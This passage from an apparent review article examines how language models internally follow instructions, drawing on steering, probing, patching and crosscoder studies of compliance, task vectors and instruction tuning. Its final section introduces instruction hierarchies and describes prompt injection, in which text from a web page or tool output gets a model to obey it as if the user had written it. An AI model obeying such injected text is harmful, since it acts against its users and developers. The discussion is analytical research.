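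Steering worked to some extent without a written constraint, and it noticeably improved compliance in two of the four models when the prompt stated one. Because steering only raises the score to its usual level, this improvement suggests that some failures happen because the model represents the constraint too weakly, either at the start or later in the reply. The other two models gained little, so their remaining failures may have other causes. The conditions favoured steering, because the researchers chose the layer for each constraint using separate prompts and left steering off if no layer helped.

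Some constraints affected the model's activations much more clearly than others. In Phi-3, activations at the last token were more similar between two unrelated requests that both included an instruction to reply in Urdu than between versions of the same request with and without that instruction. An instruction to put the reply in quotation marks had a weaker effect. Steering did poorly on an instruction to end the reply with a given sentence, because the sentence differed from prompt to prompt and averaging across prompts obscured which sentence was required.

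Length works a little differently, because it would be impractical to make a vector for every possible limit. Stolfo and colleagues made one for conciseness from instructions such as "The answer should be brief". They then varied the size of the push on a request for a film plot:

| Size of the push | Sentences | Words |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 324 |
| 5 | 9 | 228 |
| 10 | 10 | 203 |
| 20 | 3 | 81 |
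| 40 | 1 | 23 |

In a test with 200 base requests, a push of 20 also made Phi-3 obey explicit limits of one to five sentences more often. The vector came from instructions without numbers, so it generalised to new wordings of a related constraint. But it worked by making replies shorter. A signal of compliance would make replies longer when the user asks for long ones, and Stolfo and colleagues needed a different vector to do that.

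Steering Phi-3 for two constraints at once improved its compliance with both, whether the pair was format and length or lowercase letters and a banned word. The researchers added the two vectors at different layers because earlier work had found that merging several vectors into one mostly failed. If both vectors acted mainly through a common compliance signal, merging them should have been easy.

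Finally, they added vectors from the instruction-tuned Gemma models to the base versions, which improved compliance with format constraints in both sizes. In the 2B model, these vectors worked better than the base model's own. The base model must therefore already be able to use such a vector, even if it is worse at producing one from a written instruction. But each vector was for an individual format, so the transfer provides little evidence about whether all formats share a common signal.

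### Building an instruction from features

*SAIF* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used sparse autoencoders to split the change an instruction makes to a model's activations into features a person can inspect. It studied instructions to translate into French, Chinese or English, to summarise, and to include a keyword, in Gemma 2 2B and 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

With a single wording, their vectors captured that sentence and barely worked when they rephrased the instruction. They therefore wrote six versions of each instruction, some of them in Chinese, German or Japanese. For each instruction they compared 800 pairs of prompts, one with the instruction and one without, and gave every feature a score:

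score = (pairs in which the instruction switches the feature on) / (all pairs)

A feature scores 0.75 if, in 600 of the 800 pairs, it is on with the instruction and off without it. He et al. took the 15 highest-scoring features, multiplied each feature's direction by its usual strength, and added the sum to the residual stream.

For French translation in Gemma 2 2B, one of the selected features responded to "French" and "France". Another responded to names of languages and to words such as "to" and "from". Steering with only the top-ranked feature, or only the one for languages and prepositions, gave zero accuracy. Accuracy stayed near zero with fewer than five features, began to rise noticeably at about ten, peaked at 15 and then declined up to 30, the largest number tested. He et al. conclude that an instruction consists of several concepts and that features beyond the best 15 add noise.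 Yet the 14th and 15th features had no obvious connection with French or translation. One promoted words like "here" and "Below", and the other promoted fragments of computer code. Their contribution is unclear, and the best number of features might differ for another task or autoencoder.

The results depend heavily on what counts as success. GPT-4o-mini graded each reply, and the "strict" score required the reply to follow the instruction completely. The "loose" score also accepted replies that contained keywords from the instruction without carrying it out. He and colleagues report strict scores above 30% across tasks, with loose scores only slightly below those from ordinary prompting. One reply that passed the loose test for French translation began with "French Translation:" and then asked, in English, for someone to translate the text. The strict score is therefore the better measure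 of whether steering makes the model follow instructions.

Placing the instruction after the text worked better than placing it before, raising the strict score from 14% to 23% and the loose score from 47% to 64%. Most of the selected features also activated more reliably when the instruction came last, in over 80% of cases. He et al. take this as a sign of more robust processing. A simpler explanation may be that the prompt then ends with the instruction, so the activations there are likely to contain more information about it.

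### From better compliance to a mechanism

Experiments with banned words suggest that a model may not normally comply by moving along a given direction, even if pushing it along that direction makes it comply more often. Stolfo and colleagues made vectors from instructions such as "ensure the word *w* does not appear in the answer". When they checked which output tokens these vectors promoted, the banned word scored highly, so adding the vector would make the model more likely to use it. They instead made a vector for including the word and subtracted it, which reduced how often the word appeared.

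The written ban pushes the activations towards the banned word, while subtracting the word's vector pushes them away from it. When a model follows the written ban, something else must keep the word out of the output, perhaps a later component that combines "this word" with "leave it out". Subtracting the vector controls the model effectively without that step, so it must work differently from the instruction.

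The results of He and colleagues raise a similar doubt for another reason. Steering worked well only at the last layer. Moving it one layer earlier cut the loose score from 64% to 33%, and at still earlier layers the model mostly produced repetitive, irrelevant text. They see this as evidence that the last layer plays a critical role in instruction following. But after the last layer, the model only converts the final vector into scores for output tokens. A vector added there can make "French" or "translation" more likely, but no later layer can use it to work out a translation. Any further effect has to come through the words the model has already written. A reply that begins in French will tend to continue in French, and some failed replies only repeated the word "Translation". Todd and colleagues found that function vectors, by contrast, lose most of their effect in late layers.

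Different ways of imposing the same constraint also produce different text. *Don't Say It!* (2026) had models play Taboo, a game in which a player describes a word without using certain related words. When given the constraint as a written instruction, models usually complied but wrote uninformative descriptions. Blocking the words during generation produced more precise paraphrases, which occasionally gave away the target word. Steering with sparse-autoencoder features preserved related concepts but was worse at keeping the forbidden words out. If steering reproduced the effect of a written instruction, the descriptions should have been more alike. The comparison between models used only ten words, so it has little statistical power.

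A more direct test would leave the written constraint in the prompt, remove the proposed direction and see whether compliance falls. The main steering results from Stolfo and colleagues and from He and colleagues do not include such a test. Probes also don't show whether the model uses the information they detect. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* found that information about constraints was readable from the middle layers while the model processed the prompt. It did not test whether this information influences what the model reports about its constraints, and left that to further probing and interventions.

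### Whether separate vectors have a common part

A collection of vectors for particular constraints is compatible with a general signal, but it is not evidence of one. Each vector could be the sum of two parts:

vector for a constraint = common part + part specific to that constraint

Averaging the vectors for many unrelated constraints would mostly cancel the parts specific to each and leave the part they share. If that shared part marks compliance, adding it should make the model more likely to obey any constraint written in the prompt, including those left out of the average, and removing it should make the model less likely to obey any of them. Stolfo and colleagues improved compliance with each constraint by using its own vector, which could work whether or not the vectors share a common part.

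Stolfo and colleagues compared prompts that contain a constraint with prompts that don't, and they did not filter out prompts where the model went on to break the constraint. Even if their vectors share a common part, this comparison could not show that it marks compliance. The common part could instead indicate that the user has imposed some constraint, whether or not the model follows it. Heo and colleagues compared successes with failures, which is the right contrast for finding a compliance signal, but the direction they found did not generalize to new types of instruction.

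## The view that instruction following is many skills applied while writing

A third account is that a model follows instructions by applying many skills as it writes, which requires neither a stored task nor a general signal of compliance. Given "List three rivers and answer in French", the model would use separate abilities to name rivers, stop at three and write French, each when the reply requires it. Rocchetti and Ferrara, who argue for this account in most detail, call it "skillful coordination".

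If this view is right, the model should process different constraints in largely different ways, and do most of that processing while writing its reply. Either claim, about generality or about timing, could be true without the other. A model might work out how to meet many unrelated requirements before writing its first word, or have a single compliance signal that appears only as it writes.

### Nine constraints compared

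Rocchetti and Ferrara tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 0.5B. Five of their nine constraints concern form or wording: the number of characters, the number of words, valid JSON (a data format), a word to include and a word to avoid. The other four concern topic, sentiment, toxicity and formality. For each constraint, they trained specialist probes to distinguish replies that satisfy it from replies that break it. They also trained a general probe on all nine constraints. If models have one signal of compliance, the general probe should do about as well as the specialists.

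The table gives accuracy averaged over all layers and positions. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Probe | Qwen 0.5B | Gemma 2B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best specialist | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Average of the nine specialists | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Weakest specialist (topic) | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| General probe | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

Rocchetti and Ferrara's figures don't quite support their claim that general probes consistently do worse than specialists. The general probe beats the topic specialist in all three models, the sentiment specialist in Llama and the toxicity specialist in Qwen. The average specialist is a fairer comparison, since the general probe has to handle all nine constraints. The general probe scores below that average by 0.08 in Qwen, 0.07 in Gemma and 0.04 in Llama.

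A gap like this is weak evidence against a shared signal. Specialists can use cues specific to one constraint, so they would have an advantage even if all nine constraints also shared a signal. The gap is also smallest in the largest model. Rocchetti and Ferrara don't think larger models develop a more unified signal, but three models from three different families aren't enough to show whether they do.

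Probes trained on one constraint mostly did poorly on the others. One exception was Llama's topic probe, which scored 0.78 to 0.87 on sentiment and word exclusion. Rocchetti and Ferrara suggest that related constraints share some skills. This is plausible for topic and sentiment, but avoiding the word "house" has little to do with recognising sports news. They also grouped the constraints by how similar their directions were, and the groups differed between models. In Llama, character count was in a group of its own, while word count was grouped with toxicity, sentiment and word exclusion. If models relied on recognisable skills, the two counting tasks should have been close together. The results fit the idea that constraints have separate representations better than the idea that these representations match familiar linguistic skills.

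The best evidence against a shared signal comes from an experiment that removed information from the activations. For each constraint, Rocchetti and Ferrara trained a linear probe, removed the direction it had learned, and trained another probe on what remained. They repeated this until accuracy fell below 0.55, so the removed directions together held nearly everything a linear probe could use. They then removed the same directions from the activations for a different constraint and measured how much that constraint's own probe lost:

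normalised drop = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − 0.5)

For example, a probe that falls from 0.90 to 0.70 has a normalised drop of 0.20 / 0.40 = 0.5, so it has lost half its advantage over guessing.

Most removals had little effect on probes for other constraints, and removing the general probe's directions barely affected most specialists. If every specialist relied on a common signal, they should all have become much less accurate. However, a specialist could still use cues specific to its own constraint, which would hide the loss of a common signal. Rocchetti and Ferrara changed only the input to the probes and didn't run the model with the altered activations, so the experiment, which they call causal, can't show what the model's replies depend on.

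Some of the probes may also detect something other than compliance. The published example of a failed JSON reply is malformed text, which a probe could recognise without any information about the instruction. In Qwen, several directions were more active during unconstrained, open-ended text than during the constrained tasks, so they probably reflect general features of text. Llama's directions were mostly inactive during open-ended text, but the open-ended prompts had no chat template, which could explain part of that difference.

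### Whether compliance is settled before the reply begins

Rocchetti and Ferrara's results on timing look clear. At the template tokens before the reply, accuracy stayed close to 0.5 in all three models. It rose sharply once the reply began, stayed between 0.85 and 0.95, and peaked at the marker that ends the reply. They conclude that models monitor compliance as they write and do little planning beforehand.

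But their dataset guarantees chance accuracy before the reply. They collected a fixed set of texts from four language models and from sources such as news articles and film reviews, placed these texts after the prompts, and ran each model once over the result, rather than having each model write its own answers. They created failures by swapping texts between prompts. For example, a correct 20-word sentence became a failed reply to a request for five words.

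Attention only reaches backwards, so the activations at the template tokens are the same whichever text comes next. Half of the replies succeeded and half failed, and nothing in the prompt indicates which kind will follow. A probe on these activations would therefore perform at chance even if the model had fully planned a five-word sentence by the last template token, so the experiment provides no evidence against planning.

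The high accuracy during the reply is more informative. A model's activations at a given word are the same whether it wrote the preceding text or a researcher supplied it, so the probes show that the activations reflect a mismatch between a request and a reply. However, the model would rarely produce many of these mismatches itself. The term "monitoring" also seems to imply that this information affects the next word, which the probes can't show.

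Researchers need to use a model's own replies to find out whether it settles anything in advance. The general compliance signal in *Do LLMs “Know” Internally When They Follow Instructions?* (Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues, 2024) did predict success from the prompt alone. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) looked more broadly for signs of planning. They collected replies to prompts from four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and from their base versions, then trained small neural networks to predict features of each reply from the activations just before its first token.

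These activations predicted the length of the reply, the number of steps in a mathematical solution, which animal would appear in a story, which option the model would choose after explaining its reasoning, and whether an answer would be correct. Predictions were less accurate on prompts from a different dataset but remained better than chance. Accuracy for story animals and answer correctness was high at the start of the reply, dropped in the middle and rose again towards the end. Dong and colleagues suggest that the model starts with an outline, then works more locally, and finally has enough text for the outcome to be clear.

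These predictions don't necessarily show that a model has a plan. A person could guess that a request for an essay will get a longer reply than a trivia question, and a probe could make similar predictions from the subject of the prompt. The experiments also included no interventions. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) used probes and activation patching on three families of open models with up to 70 billion parameters. In all three, information about later text became readable at a line break as the models grew. But whether a model formed a planning site, a position whose activations shape the later text, depended on its size and architecture, not simply on how readable the information was.

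A model has to handle some constraints at least partly while it writes. To stop at 100 words, for example, it needs some estimate of how much it has already written. In *LARFT*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters to count the words in their own finished replies, while also rewarding them for meeting a target length. On tests of length instructions, the models scored about 21 points higher on average than before training, and 4.6 points higher than with the best competing method. This suggests that models miss length targets partly because they are bad at counting, which a general tendency to comply wouldn't fix. But the models counted after the reply was finished, so the result doesn't show how they track length while writing.

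### Whether an instruction changes how a model reads a text

When a user asks whether a sentence is grammatical, the question could change how the model processes the sentence, or the model could process the sentence as usual and use the question only when it answers. Waldis, Choshen and colleagues (2026) tried to find out which happens in *Instructions shape Production of Language, not Processing*. Their main experiments tested Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo-2 7B and Qwen2.5 7B on five yes/no tasks with 5,000 items each. The tasks covered grammar, stereotypes, coherent reasoning, world knowledge and theory of mind (here, judging assumptions about events in a story). In the world-knowledge task, for example, a model had to decide whether this text was plausible: "Ali is 35 years older than Wei. Ali is Wei's child."

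Each item appeared in three forms: with the instruction before the text, with the instruction after it, and with four worked examples instead of an instruction. Waldis and colleagues trained separate probes to predict the correct judgement from the activations at the text's tokens and at the answer's tokens. Across the three forms, probe accuracy varied by at most ±0.7 percentage points at the text and ±2.2 points at the answer.

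When the instruction comes after the text, the text's tokens can't contain any information about it. Yet the correct judgement could be read from those tokens about as well as when the instruction came first. Models therefore seem to compute much of what they need to judge a sentence whether or not they are asked to.

The variation at the answer was also small, and the models' average accuracy ranged only from about 63% to 66%. But many individual answers changed with the form. The two forms with an instruction led to the same result on 77% of items, and all three forms did so on only 48%.

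Waldis and colleagues then compared probe accuracy with the accuracy of the models' answers across models, tasks and prompt forms. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings match, −1 when one reverses the other, and close to 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was −0.15 for probes at the text and 0.62 for probes at the answer. They also calculated correlations over individual items within each task:

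| Task | Probe at the text | Probe at the answer |
|---|---|---|
| World knowledge | 0.29 | 0.70 |
| Stereotypes | 0.29 | 0.58 |
| Grammar | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| Coherent reasoning | 0.21 | 0.53 |
| Theory of mind | 0.15 | 0.22 |

Within tasks, information at the text is related to the model's answers, though less closely than information at the answer. The figure of −0.15 is therefore probably partly due to differences between tasks and models.

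The method may also partly explain why the correlation is stronger at the answer. The vector at an answer token starts as the vector for the model's own answer, such as "yes" or "no", so a probe there could partly be detecting the answer itself. Consistent with this, the probes at the answer matched the models' behaviour most closely in the early layers, where the model has added little to that starting vector.

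### Blocking attention to the instruction

Waldis and colleagues also intervened on the model's computation. They placed the instruction first and blocked attention to it from certain later positions. The full version blocked attention from both the text and the answer. The partial version blocked it only from the text, so the model processed the text without access to the instruction but could still use the instruction when answering.

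| Change in percentage points | Full block | Partial block |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the model's answers | −58.0 | −4.0 |
| Accuracy of probes at the text | −0.8 | −0.8 |

The full block reduced the accuracy of probes at the answer by only 3.0 points, so most of the information about the correct judgement remained even though the models' answers had collapsed. Waldis and colleagues conclude that instructions mainly control how a model expresses information it has already computed.

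The drop of 58 points exaggerates this effect. The models normally scored about 66%, so the full block left them at about 8%. Guessing between "yes" and "no" would score about 50%, so the models must mostly have stopped giving either answer. The block had removed both the question and the requirement to answer only "yes" or "no". Waldis and colleagues acknowledge this problem and treat the 58 points as an upper bound.

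The partial block is a better test, because the model still has access to the allowed answers. Its small average effect is good evidence that these models don't need the instruction while they process the text. But the effect varied a lot between tasks. Accuracy fell by 13 points on grammar, barely changed on world knowledge and coherent reasoning, and rose by 6 points on theory of mind. The instruction therefore seems to help the model process the sentence in grammar tasks but interfere in theory of mind tasks.

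In a separate test, Waldis and colleagues reversed the labels, so that "no" meant an acceptable text, and accuracy fell by up to 20.9 points. The correct judgement could still be read from the models' internal states almost as well as before, both at the text and at the answer. The models apparently still distinguished good texts from bad ones but often failed to turn that judgement into the word the instruction required.

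These results support the claim about timing, at least for one-word answers. They don't show that instruction following consists of many skills, since a single mechanism acting at the answer could produce the same pattern. They are also compatible with the instruction vectors that Bigoulaeva and colleagues found at the end of an instruction. The model could form such a vector early and retrieve it only when answering, in which case the full block would cut off both the vector and the rest of the instruction. The partial block counts against the more specific idea that a stored task has to shape how the model processes everything after it.

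### Task representations that appear just before an answer

In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) studied the timing of task vectors, the representations that Hendel and colleagues had extracted from prompts with worked examples. They used base versions of Gemma 3 with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters and repeated the main experiments on three Qwen3 models. Each example had the same layout, such as "Q: true A: false", so they could compare the same formatting tokens across tasks.

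At each of these tokens, they trained a linear classifier to identify which of 14 simple tasks the examples demonstrated. They also copied the token's activation into the matching position of a prompt without examples and checked whether the model then performed the task. They call a representation that passes this copying test "transferrable".

The classifier was almost perfect at every formatting token once the model had seen one full example. It also did well on nine list tasks that share the same vocabulary, so it wasn't just recognising typical words. In the patching experiments, only activations from the last colon before the answer restored much of the model's performance on most tasks, and they worked better when the prompt contained more examples. Activations from the other formatting tokens restored almost none. The model carries information about the task throughout the prompt,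 but this information can usually produce an answer only at the position where the answer begins.

The contrast is less sharp than it first appears, because activations from the colon after "Q" had some effect when the researchers copied them to the colon before the answer rather than to their original position. Some usable information about the task is therefore already present at the earlier colon, and the result depends partly on where the researchers copy it. The information may also be spread over several tokens or layers, which Li and colleagues could have missed because they patched one token at one layer.

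Patching failed on two of the 14 tasks in all three Gemma models. Both involved counting how many items in a list belong to a category. Given "snake, gold, indigo", the model should answer "two" because the list contains two colours. The models became much better at these tasks with more examples, but the task vectors recovered less than half of that performance. Li and colleagues suggest that counting requires a model to keep track of intermediate results, which a single vector may not capture. In the Qwen3 models, patching also failed on translation into French and picking the first word of a list, so this explanation can't cover every case.

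Longer answers provide the strongest support for the idea that a model applies tasks as it writes. Some prompts required a different operation for each word. Given "upper, Greece, artists", the model had to give an antonym, a capital city and a French translation, so the correct answer was "lower, Athens, artistes". A task vector from the colon before the answer usually let the model produce the first item but not the rest. When a task applied one operation to every word or rearranged a whole list, the vector's effect sometimes lasted for the entire answer.

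Li and colleagues then looked for the later operations at the commas in the answer. They copied the activation at a comma in a prompt with eight examples to the matching comma in a run without examples. In the Gemma models, the next item was then correct 30% to 46% of the time, compared with less than 1% when they copied the activation from the colon. The items after that were almost always wrong. This is causal evidence that a model can form a usable representation of one part of a task just before carrying it out, and another for the next part.

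The comma patches still worked less well than patches for single tasks, and Li and colleagues suspect that the full representation is spread across the colon and the commas. All of their prompts used worked examples, and Davidson and colleagues had found that examples and written instructions mostly rely on different attention heads. The commas also marked where one operation ended and the next began, whereas an instruction such as "answer in French" applies to every word of the reply. These experiments don't show whether a model has to form a new representation of such an instruction as it writes.

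## What instruction tuning adds, and where the three views conflict

Instruction tuning usually takes far less computation than the training that produces a base model. It could still build new mechanisms for handling instructions, or it could activate ones the base model already has. The difference matters for all three accounts, because a stored task, a compliance signal or a set of skills might exist before tuning but go unused.

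### How little tuning is enough

In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained base models on 1,030 good replies without showing them the requests. A model might see a recipe for tiramisu but not the question it answered. They then used a language model to compare these models' replies with those of models tuned in the normal way, where a 50% win rate would mean the two were equally good. They also tried training on a single type of task, and adjusting a base model's output with three handwritten rules and no training.

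| Change to the base model | Llama-2-7B win rate | OLMo-7B win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Replies without requests | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| Maths problems only | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems only | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes only | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Python code only | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Chess games only | 2.1% | 6.3% |
| Three rules, no training | 24.4% | – |

Training on replies alone gives models almost no information about which reply belongs to which request, so they must have learned that in pretraining. A few replies restate the request, but OLMo's win rate was still 43.3% after those restatements were removed. Llama-2's pretraining data may have included instructions with answers. OLMo's results were similar, although its developers did not deliberately include any.

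Training on one type of task mostly didn't confine the models to that task. The model trained on maths problems gave ordinary answers to other questions, though it often ended them with the four hashes and a number that marked the solutions in its training data. The exception was the chess model, which replied to almost everything with a chess game.

The three rules made the reply more likely to end as it grew longer, penalised repeated tokens, and changed the scores of 15 tokens by fixed amounts. None depended on the user's request, so the base model had to supply any connection between the request and the reply. Removing any one rule cut the win rate to between 10% and 16%.

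Hewitt and colleagues also tested how often a model gives the right reply to an instruction a higher probability than a good reply to a different instruction. Base Llama-2 did so 80.4% of the time and the tuned version 77.4%. This test may mostly measure whether the reply is on topic, since a tiramisu recipe shares words with a request for one. It is also noisy because a reply's probability falls with its length, so a short unrelated reply can score higher than a long relevant one. The results show that base models can already match replies to requests, but not that they can reliably stop after three items or avoid a given word.

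### What changes inside the model

*From Language Modeling to Instruction Following* (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) compared the base model LLaMA with Vicuna, a chat model built from it. The paper estimated how much removing each word of the prompt would change the probability of each word in the reply, and gave prompt words a higher score if they influenced many words of the reply. Instruction words scored higher in Vicuna than in LLaMA on all three sets of prompts (1.13 against 0.94, 1.56 against 1.27, and 1.34 against 1.18).

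Vicuna's scores were also higher when its reply followed the instruction than when it didn't. The difference between the models could therefore partly reflect Vicuna's higher success rate. If LLaMA ignores an instruction, the instruction's words will have little influence on the reply.

Wu and colleagues then used the weights of the attention heads to work out which pairs of words each head connects. For 45 instruction verbs such as "write" and "classify", they counted the heads that gained connections and those that lost them. In LLaMA's first eight layers, 66% of the heads that changed gained connections, compared with 50% for ordinary verbs, meaning that as many heads gained connections as lost them. In Mistral's first eight layers, the figures were 69% and 53%. The differences in later layers were not statistically significant.

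Their method may be less sensitive in later layers because it uses the vectors that tokens have when they enter the model, which are a poorer guide to what a deep layer receives. *Roles of Scaling and Instruction Tuning in Language Perception* (2023) instead measured how attention changed when a sentence came with an instruction. Attention changed even in base LLaMA, but the effect faded with depth. In two chat models built from LLaMA, the effect grew stronger in the deeper layers.

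Instruction tuning changed the feed-forward layers only slightly. When Wu and colleagues had ChatGPT label the main directions in these layers' weights, the share relevant to writing rose from 51.5% before tuning to 53.5% after, and the share relevant to translation fell from 26.3% to 25.3%.

Tuning also changes which heads produce function vectors. Davidson and colleagues found that, in base models, the heads used only for written instructions were several layers deeper on average than those used only for worked examples. In tuned models, the two groups were at almost the same depth. The number of heads used for both stayed the same, so tuning does not seem to merge the two mechanisms.

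### Forming a task representation or using it

Bigoulaeva and colleagues argue that base models already form instruction vectors, and that tuning enables these vectors to select later circuits. The first claim has good support, because the linear probe that identified tasks from the end of the instruction worked in base models as well as tuned ones. Tuning did change which layers mattered most when patched. Patching also helped the tuned 7-billion-parameter models more than the base version, but the 1-billion-parameter models showed no consistent pattern.

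The second half is doubtful. If a base model's later layers could not use an instruction vector, patching one in should have little effect. Yet patching improved the flying task more in the 1-billion-parameter base model than in the same model after supervised fine-tuning.

The steering results of Stolfo and colleagues suggest almost the opposite. Base Gemma models could already use vectors from the tuned versions, so tuning may have helped mainly by teaching the models to produce better vectors from written instructions. The two studies used different tasks and interventions, so both findings could hold for the cases tested.

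*Heads up! Large Language Models Can Perform Tasks Without Your Instruction* (2025) reports that switching off chosen attention heads made models perform particular tasks without an instruction or any change to their weights. This adds some support for the idea that selecting existing components can make a model perform a task, but it does not show that a written instruction selects the same heads.

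Waldis and colleagues compared base and tuned models on their yes/no tasks. Probes at the tokens of the text gave similar results in both, though accuracy was slightly higher in the upper layers of tuned models. Probes at the answer did much better in tuned models. The researchers conclude that tuning mainly changes how a model expresses information and has little effect on what it takes from the text.

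The result at the text is better evidence for this conclusion than the result at the answer, because probes at the answer can partly detect the answer itself. A model that answers correctly more often will be easier to probe there, whatever else has changed. Larger models showed the same pattern as tuned ones. From the smallest to the largest Qwen2.5 model, the probes' measure of information rose by 46% at the answer and 30% at the text.

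Tuning may still affect how models process other kinds of input. *Automatic or Controlled?* (2026) compares how base and tuned models handle repeated items and argues that tuning shifts the default from automatic to controlled processing.

### Features found only in the chat model

In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B to look for concepts that appear only after tuning. They used a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that describes the activations of two models with one shared list of features. Each feature has a separate vector in each model, so a feature whose vector has almost no length in the base model may be something tuning added.

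For feature j, let aⱼ be its strength on a given input, and bⱼ and cⱼ its directions in the base and chat models. Leaving out a constant term, the crosscoder learns:

base activation ≈ sum of aⱼ bⱼ

chat activation ≈ sum of aⱼ cⱼ

The following score then compares the lengths of the two directions:

score = ½ × (1 + (length of cⱼ − length of bⱼ) / (the greater length))

A score of 1 means only the chat model has the feature, 0.5 means it is equally strong in both, and 0 means only the base model has it. If the lengths are 2.0 in the chat model and 0.1 in the base model, the score is 0.975.

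Standard crosscoder training can make this score misleading. It penalises long directions, so a feature's base direction can shrink to zero even when the base model weakly represents the concept. The crosscoder can also rebuild the concept in the base model from other features. Minder and colleagues checked how well each supposedly chat-only feature could help explain the base model's activations, and found that most were not specific to the chat model. They then trained a crosscoder that limits the number of active features instead of penalising long directions, and most of its chat-only features passed the same check.

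Some of these features respond to harmful requests, false statements by the user or questions about the model's own feelings. Others respond to requests for a summary, a rewrite or a particular length, so they relate directly to instructions.

To test whether the features affect the output, Minder and colleagues took the base model's activations at a middle layer, added a set of chat features, and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They measured the gap between the resulting next-token probabilities and those of the unaltered chat model. They ranked 3,176 features by how specific they were to the chat model. At the second to tenth tokens of the reply, adding the top half closed 50% of the gap, while adding the bottom half closed 6%. Because the later layers came from the chat model, the test does not show that these features would turn a base model into a chat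 model.

About 40% of the chat-only features were active mainly at template tokens. Using the chat model's activations only at those tokens reduced the gap at least as much as adding the top half of the features. The chat model may therefore gather information about the request and prepare its reply at template tokens. Part of the effect could have a simpler cause. A base model sees few chat templates in training, so its activations at those tokens may not be useful to the chat model's later layers.

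A crosscoder also can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that has started to respond to different inputs. So even a true chat-only feature could be one that tuning adapted from the base model. The evidence suggests that base models can already match replies to simple requests, and that tuning makes this ability more reliable and changes when the model uses it. It is less clear how much tuning adds for exact constraints, such as word limits.

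### Different measurements behind the three views

Studies that support different accounts of instruction following often measured different things.

| Study | Where it looked | Tasks | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and colleagues | Last token of the prompt | Simple tasks such as naming capitals | Added vectors |
| Bigoulaeva and colleagues | Last token of the instruction | Eight tasks with short answers | Probes, patching and path tracing |
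| Heo and colleagues | Prompt, before the reply | Constraints on format and wording | Probes and steering |
| Rocchetti and Ferrara | Template and reply | Nine constraints on form and content | Probes on supplied replies |
| Waldis and colleagues | Text being judged and answer | Five yes/no tasks | Probes and blocked attention |
| Li and colleagues | Formatting tokens before and during the answer | Tasks shown by examples | Probes and patching |

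**Before or during the reply.** Heo and colleagues could predict before the reply whether the model would comply, but Rocchetti and Ferrara could not. These results don't conflict, because only Heo and colleagues used the model's own replies.

Bigoulaeva and colleagues describe task processing as eager and Li and colleagues describe it as just-in-time, but their results are closer than these terms suggest. Both found some usable information about the task at an early position, but that information had only a limited effect from there. A model could store part of the task early and complete the representation when it starts to answer, which also fits the results of Waldis and colleagues. The open question is how much the reply depends on the stored representation and how much the model goes back to the instruction as it writes.

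**General or specific.** "General" has several meanings in these studies. An instruction vector is general if it persists when the instruction is reworded, and probes by Bigoulaeva and colleagues suggest that it does. A compliance signal can be general across subjects or across types of constraint, and the one Heo and colleagues found was general only across subjects. Rocchetti and Ferrara also found little transfer between constraints, so the two studies mostly agree on this point despite their different conclusions.

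A model could also use the same early heads to process every instruction but store something different for each one. Sharing those heads would not give the model a general compliance signal. It is still unclear whether constraints share a smaller common part that affects the reply.

Davidson et al. and Bigoulaeva et al. showed that a vector can partly replace a missing instruction, and Heo et al. showed that pushing activations along a direction can improve compliance. Neither result shows that the model relies on the same vector or direction when the instruction is present. Waldis et al. showed that answers depend on access to the instruction, but did not establish whether the model uses the original words or a stored summary. Rocchetti and Ferrara's probes read information from the model's activations but don't test whether that information affects the reply.

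Hendel and colleagues came closer to testing the three accounts when they gave a model a task vector that conflicted with the worked examples in its prompt. The model mostly followed the vector. A similar conflict between a written instruction and a stored representation would be a stronger test.

### An experiment that could decide between them

The experiment would need one model, one set of tasks and replies the model generated itself. OLMo-2 would suit it because its developers released versions from before and after tuning. The tasks should include constraints that a model might handle at different times, such as answering in French, writing exactly three sentences and avoiding a word.

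Researchers could first sample many replies to each prompt. The model's state before the reply is identical each time, so it can only explain why some prompts succeed more often than others, not why attempts with the same prompt differ. Comparing the variation in success within prompts to the variation between them would show how much of the outcome could be determined before the first word of the reply.

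The next step would be to take a prompt that asks for French and replace the activations at its last instruction token and template tokens with those from a prompt that asks for German. Researchers would run this once with the reply tokens able to attend to the rest of the instruction and once with that attention blocked. If the model relies on a stored task, it should write German in both cases. If it writes German only when attention is blocked, it can use the stored task but normally relies on the earlier instruction tokens.

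They could also intervene during the reply by placing the same half-written reply after both prompts and copying activations at its last token from one run to the other. If this changes the next sentence but the earlier intervention has little effect, the model must process the instruction mostly as it writes. To test for a general compliance signal, they could remove any direction that the constraints share at both positions.

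The answer could differ between constraints. A model might set its output language before it starts writing but track a sentence limit only as it writes. Running the same interventions on the base model would show whether tuning created these dependencies or strengthened existing ones.

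## How models tell who is giving an instruction

The experiments described so far gave a model one instruction from one user. In everyday use, an assistant receives text from several sources in a single sequence. The developer's system message usually comes first, followed by the user's messages, the model's earlier replies, and the output of tools such as a web search. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and that text joins the sequence. When two of these texts give conflicting instructions, the model can follow only one.

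Developers train models to resolve conflicts between instructions with an instruction hierarchy, a ranking of sources that Wallace and colleagues proposed in 2024. System messages outrank user messages, which outrank tool outputs. The model should use tool outputs as information but not follow instructions in them. Prompt injection defeats this ranking by getting the model to follow text from a web page as if the user had written it.

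A model could follow an instruction in text from a tool in two ways. It could register that the text came from a tool and follow it anyway, or it could represent the text as if the user had written it. The reply would look the same in both cases, so researchers have to examine the model's activations to tell which one occurred.

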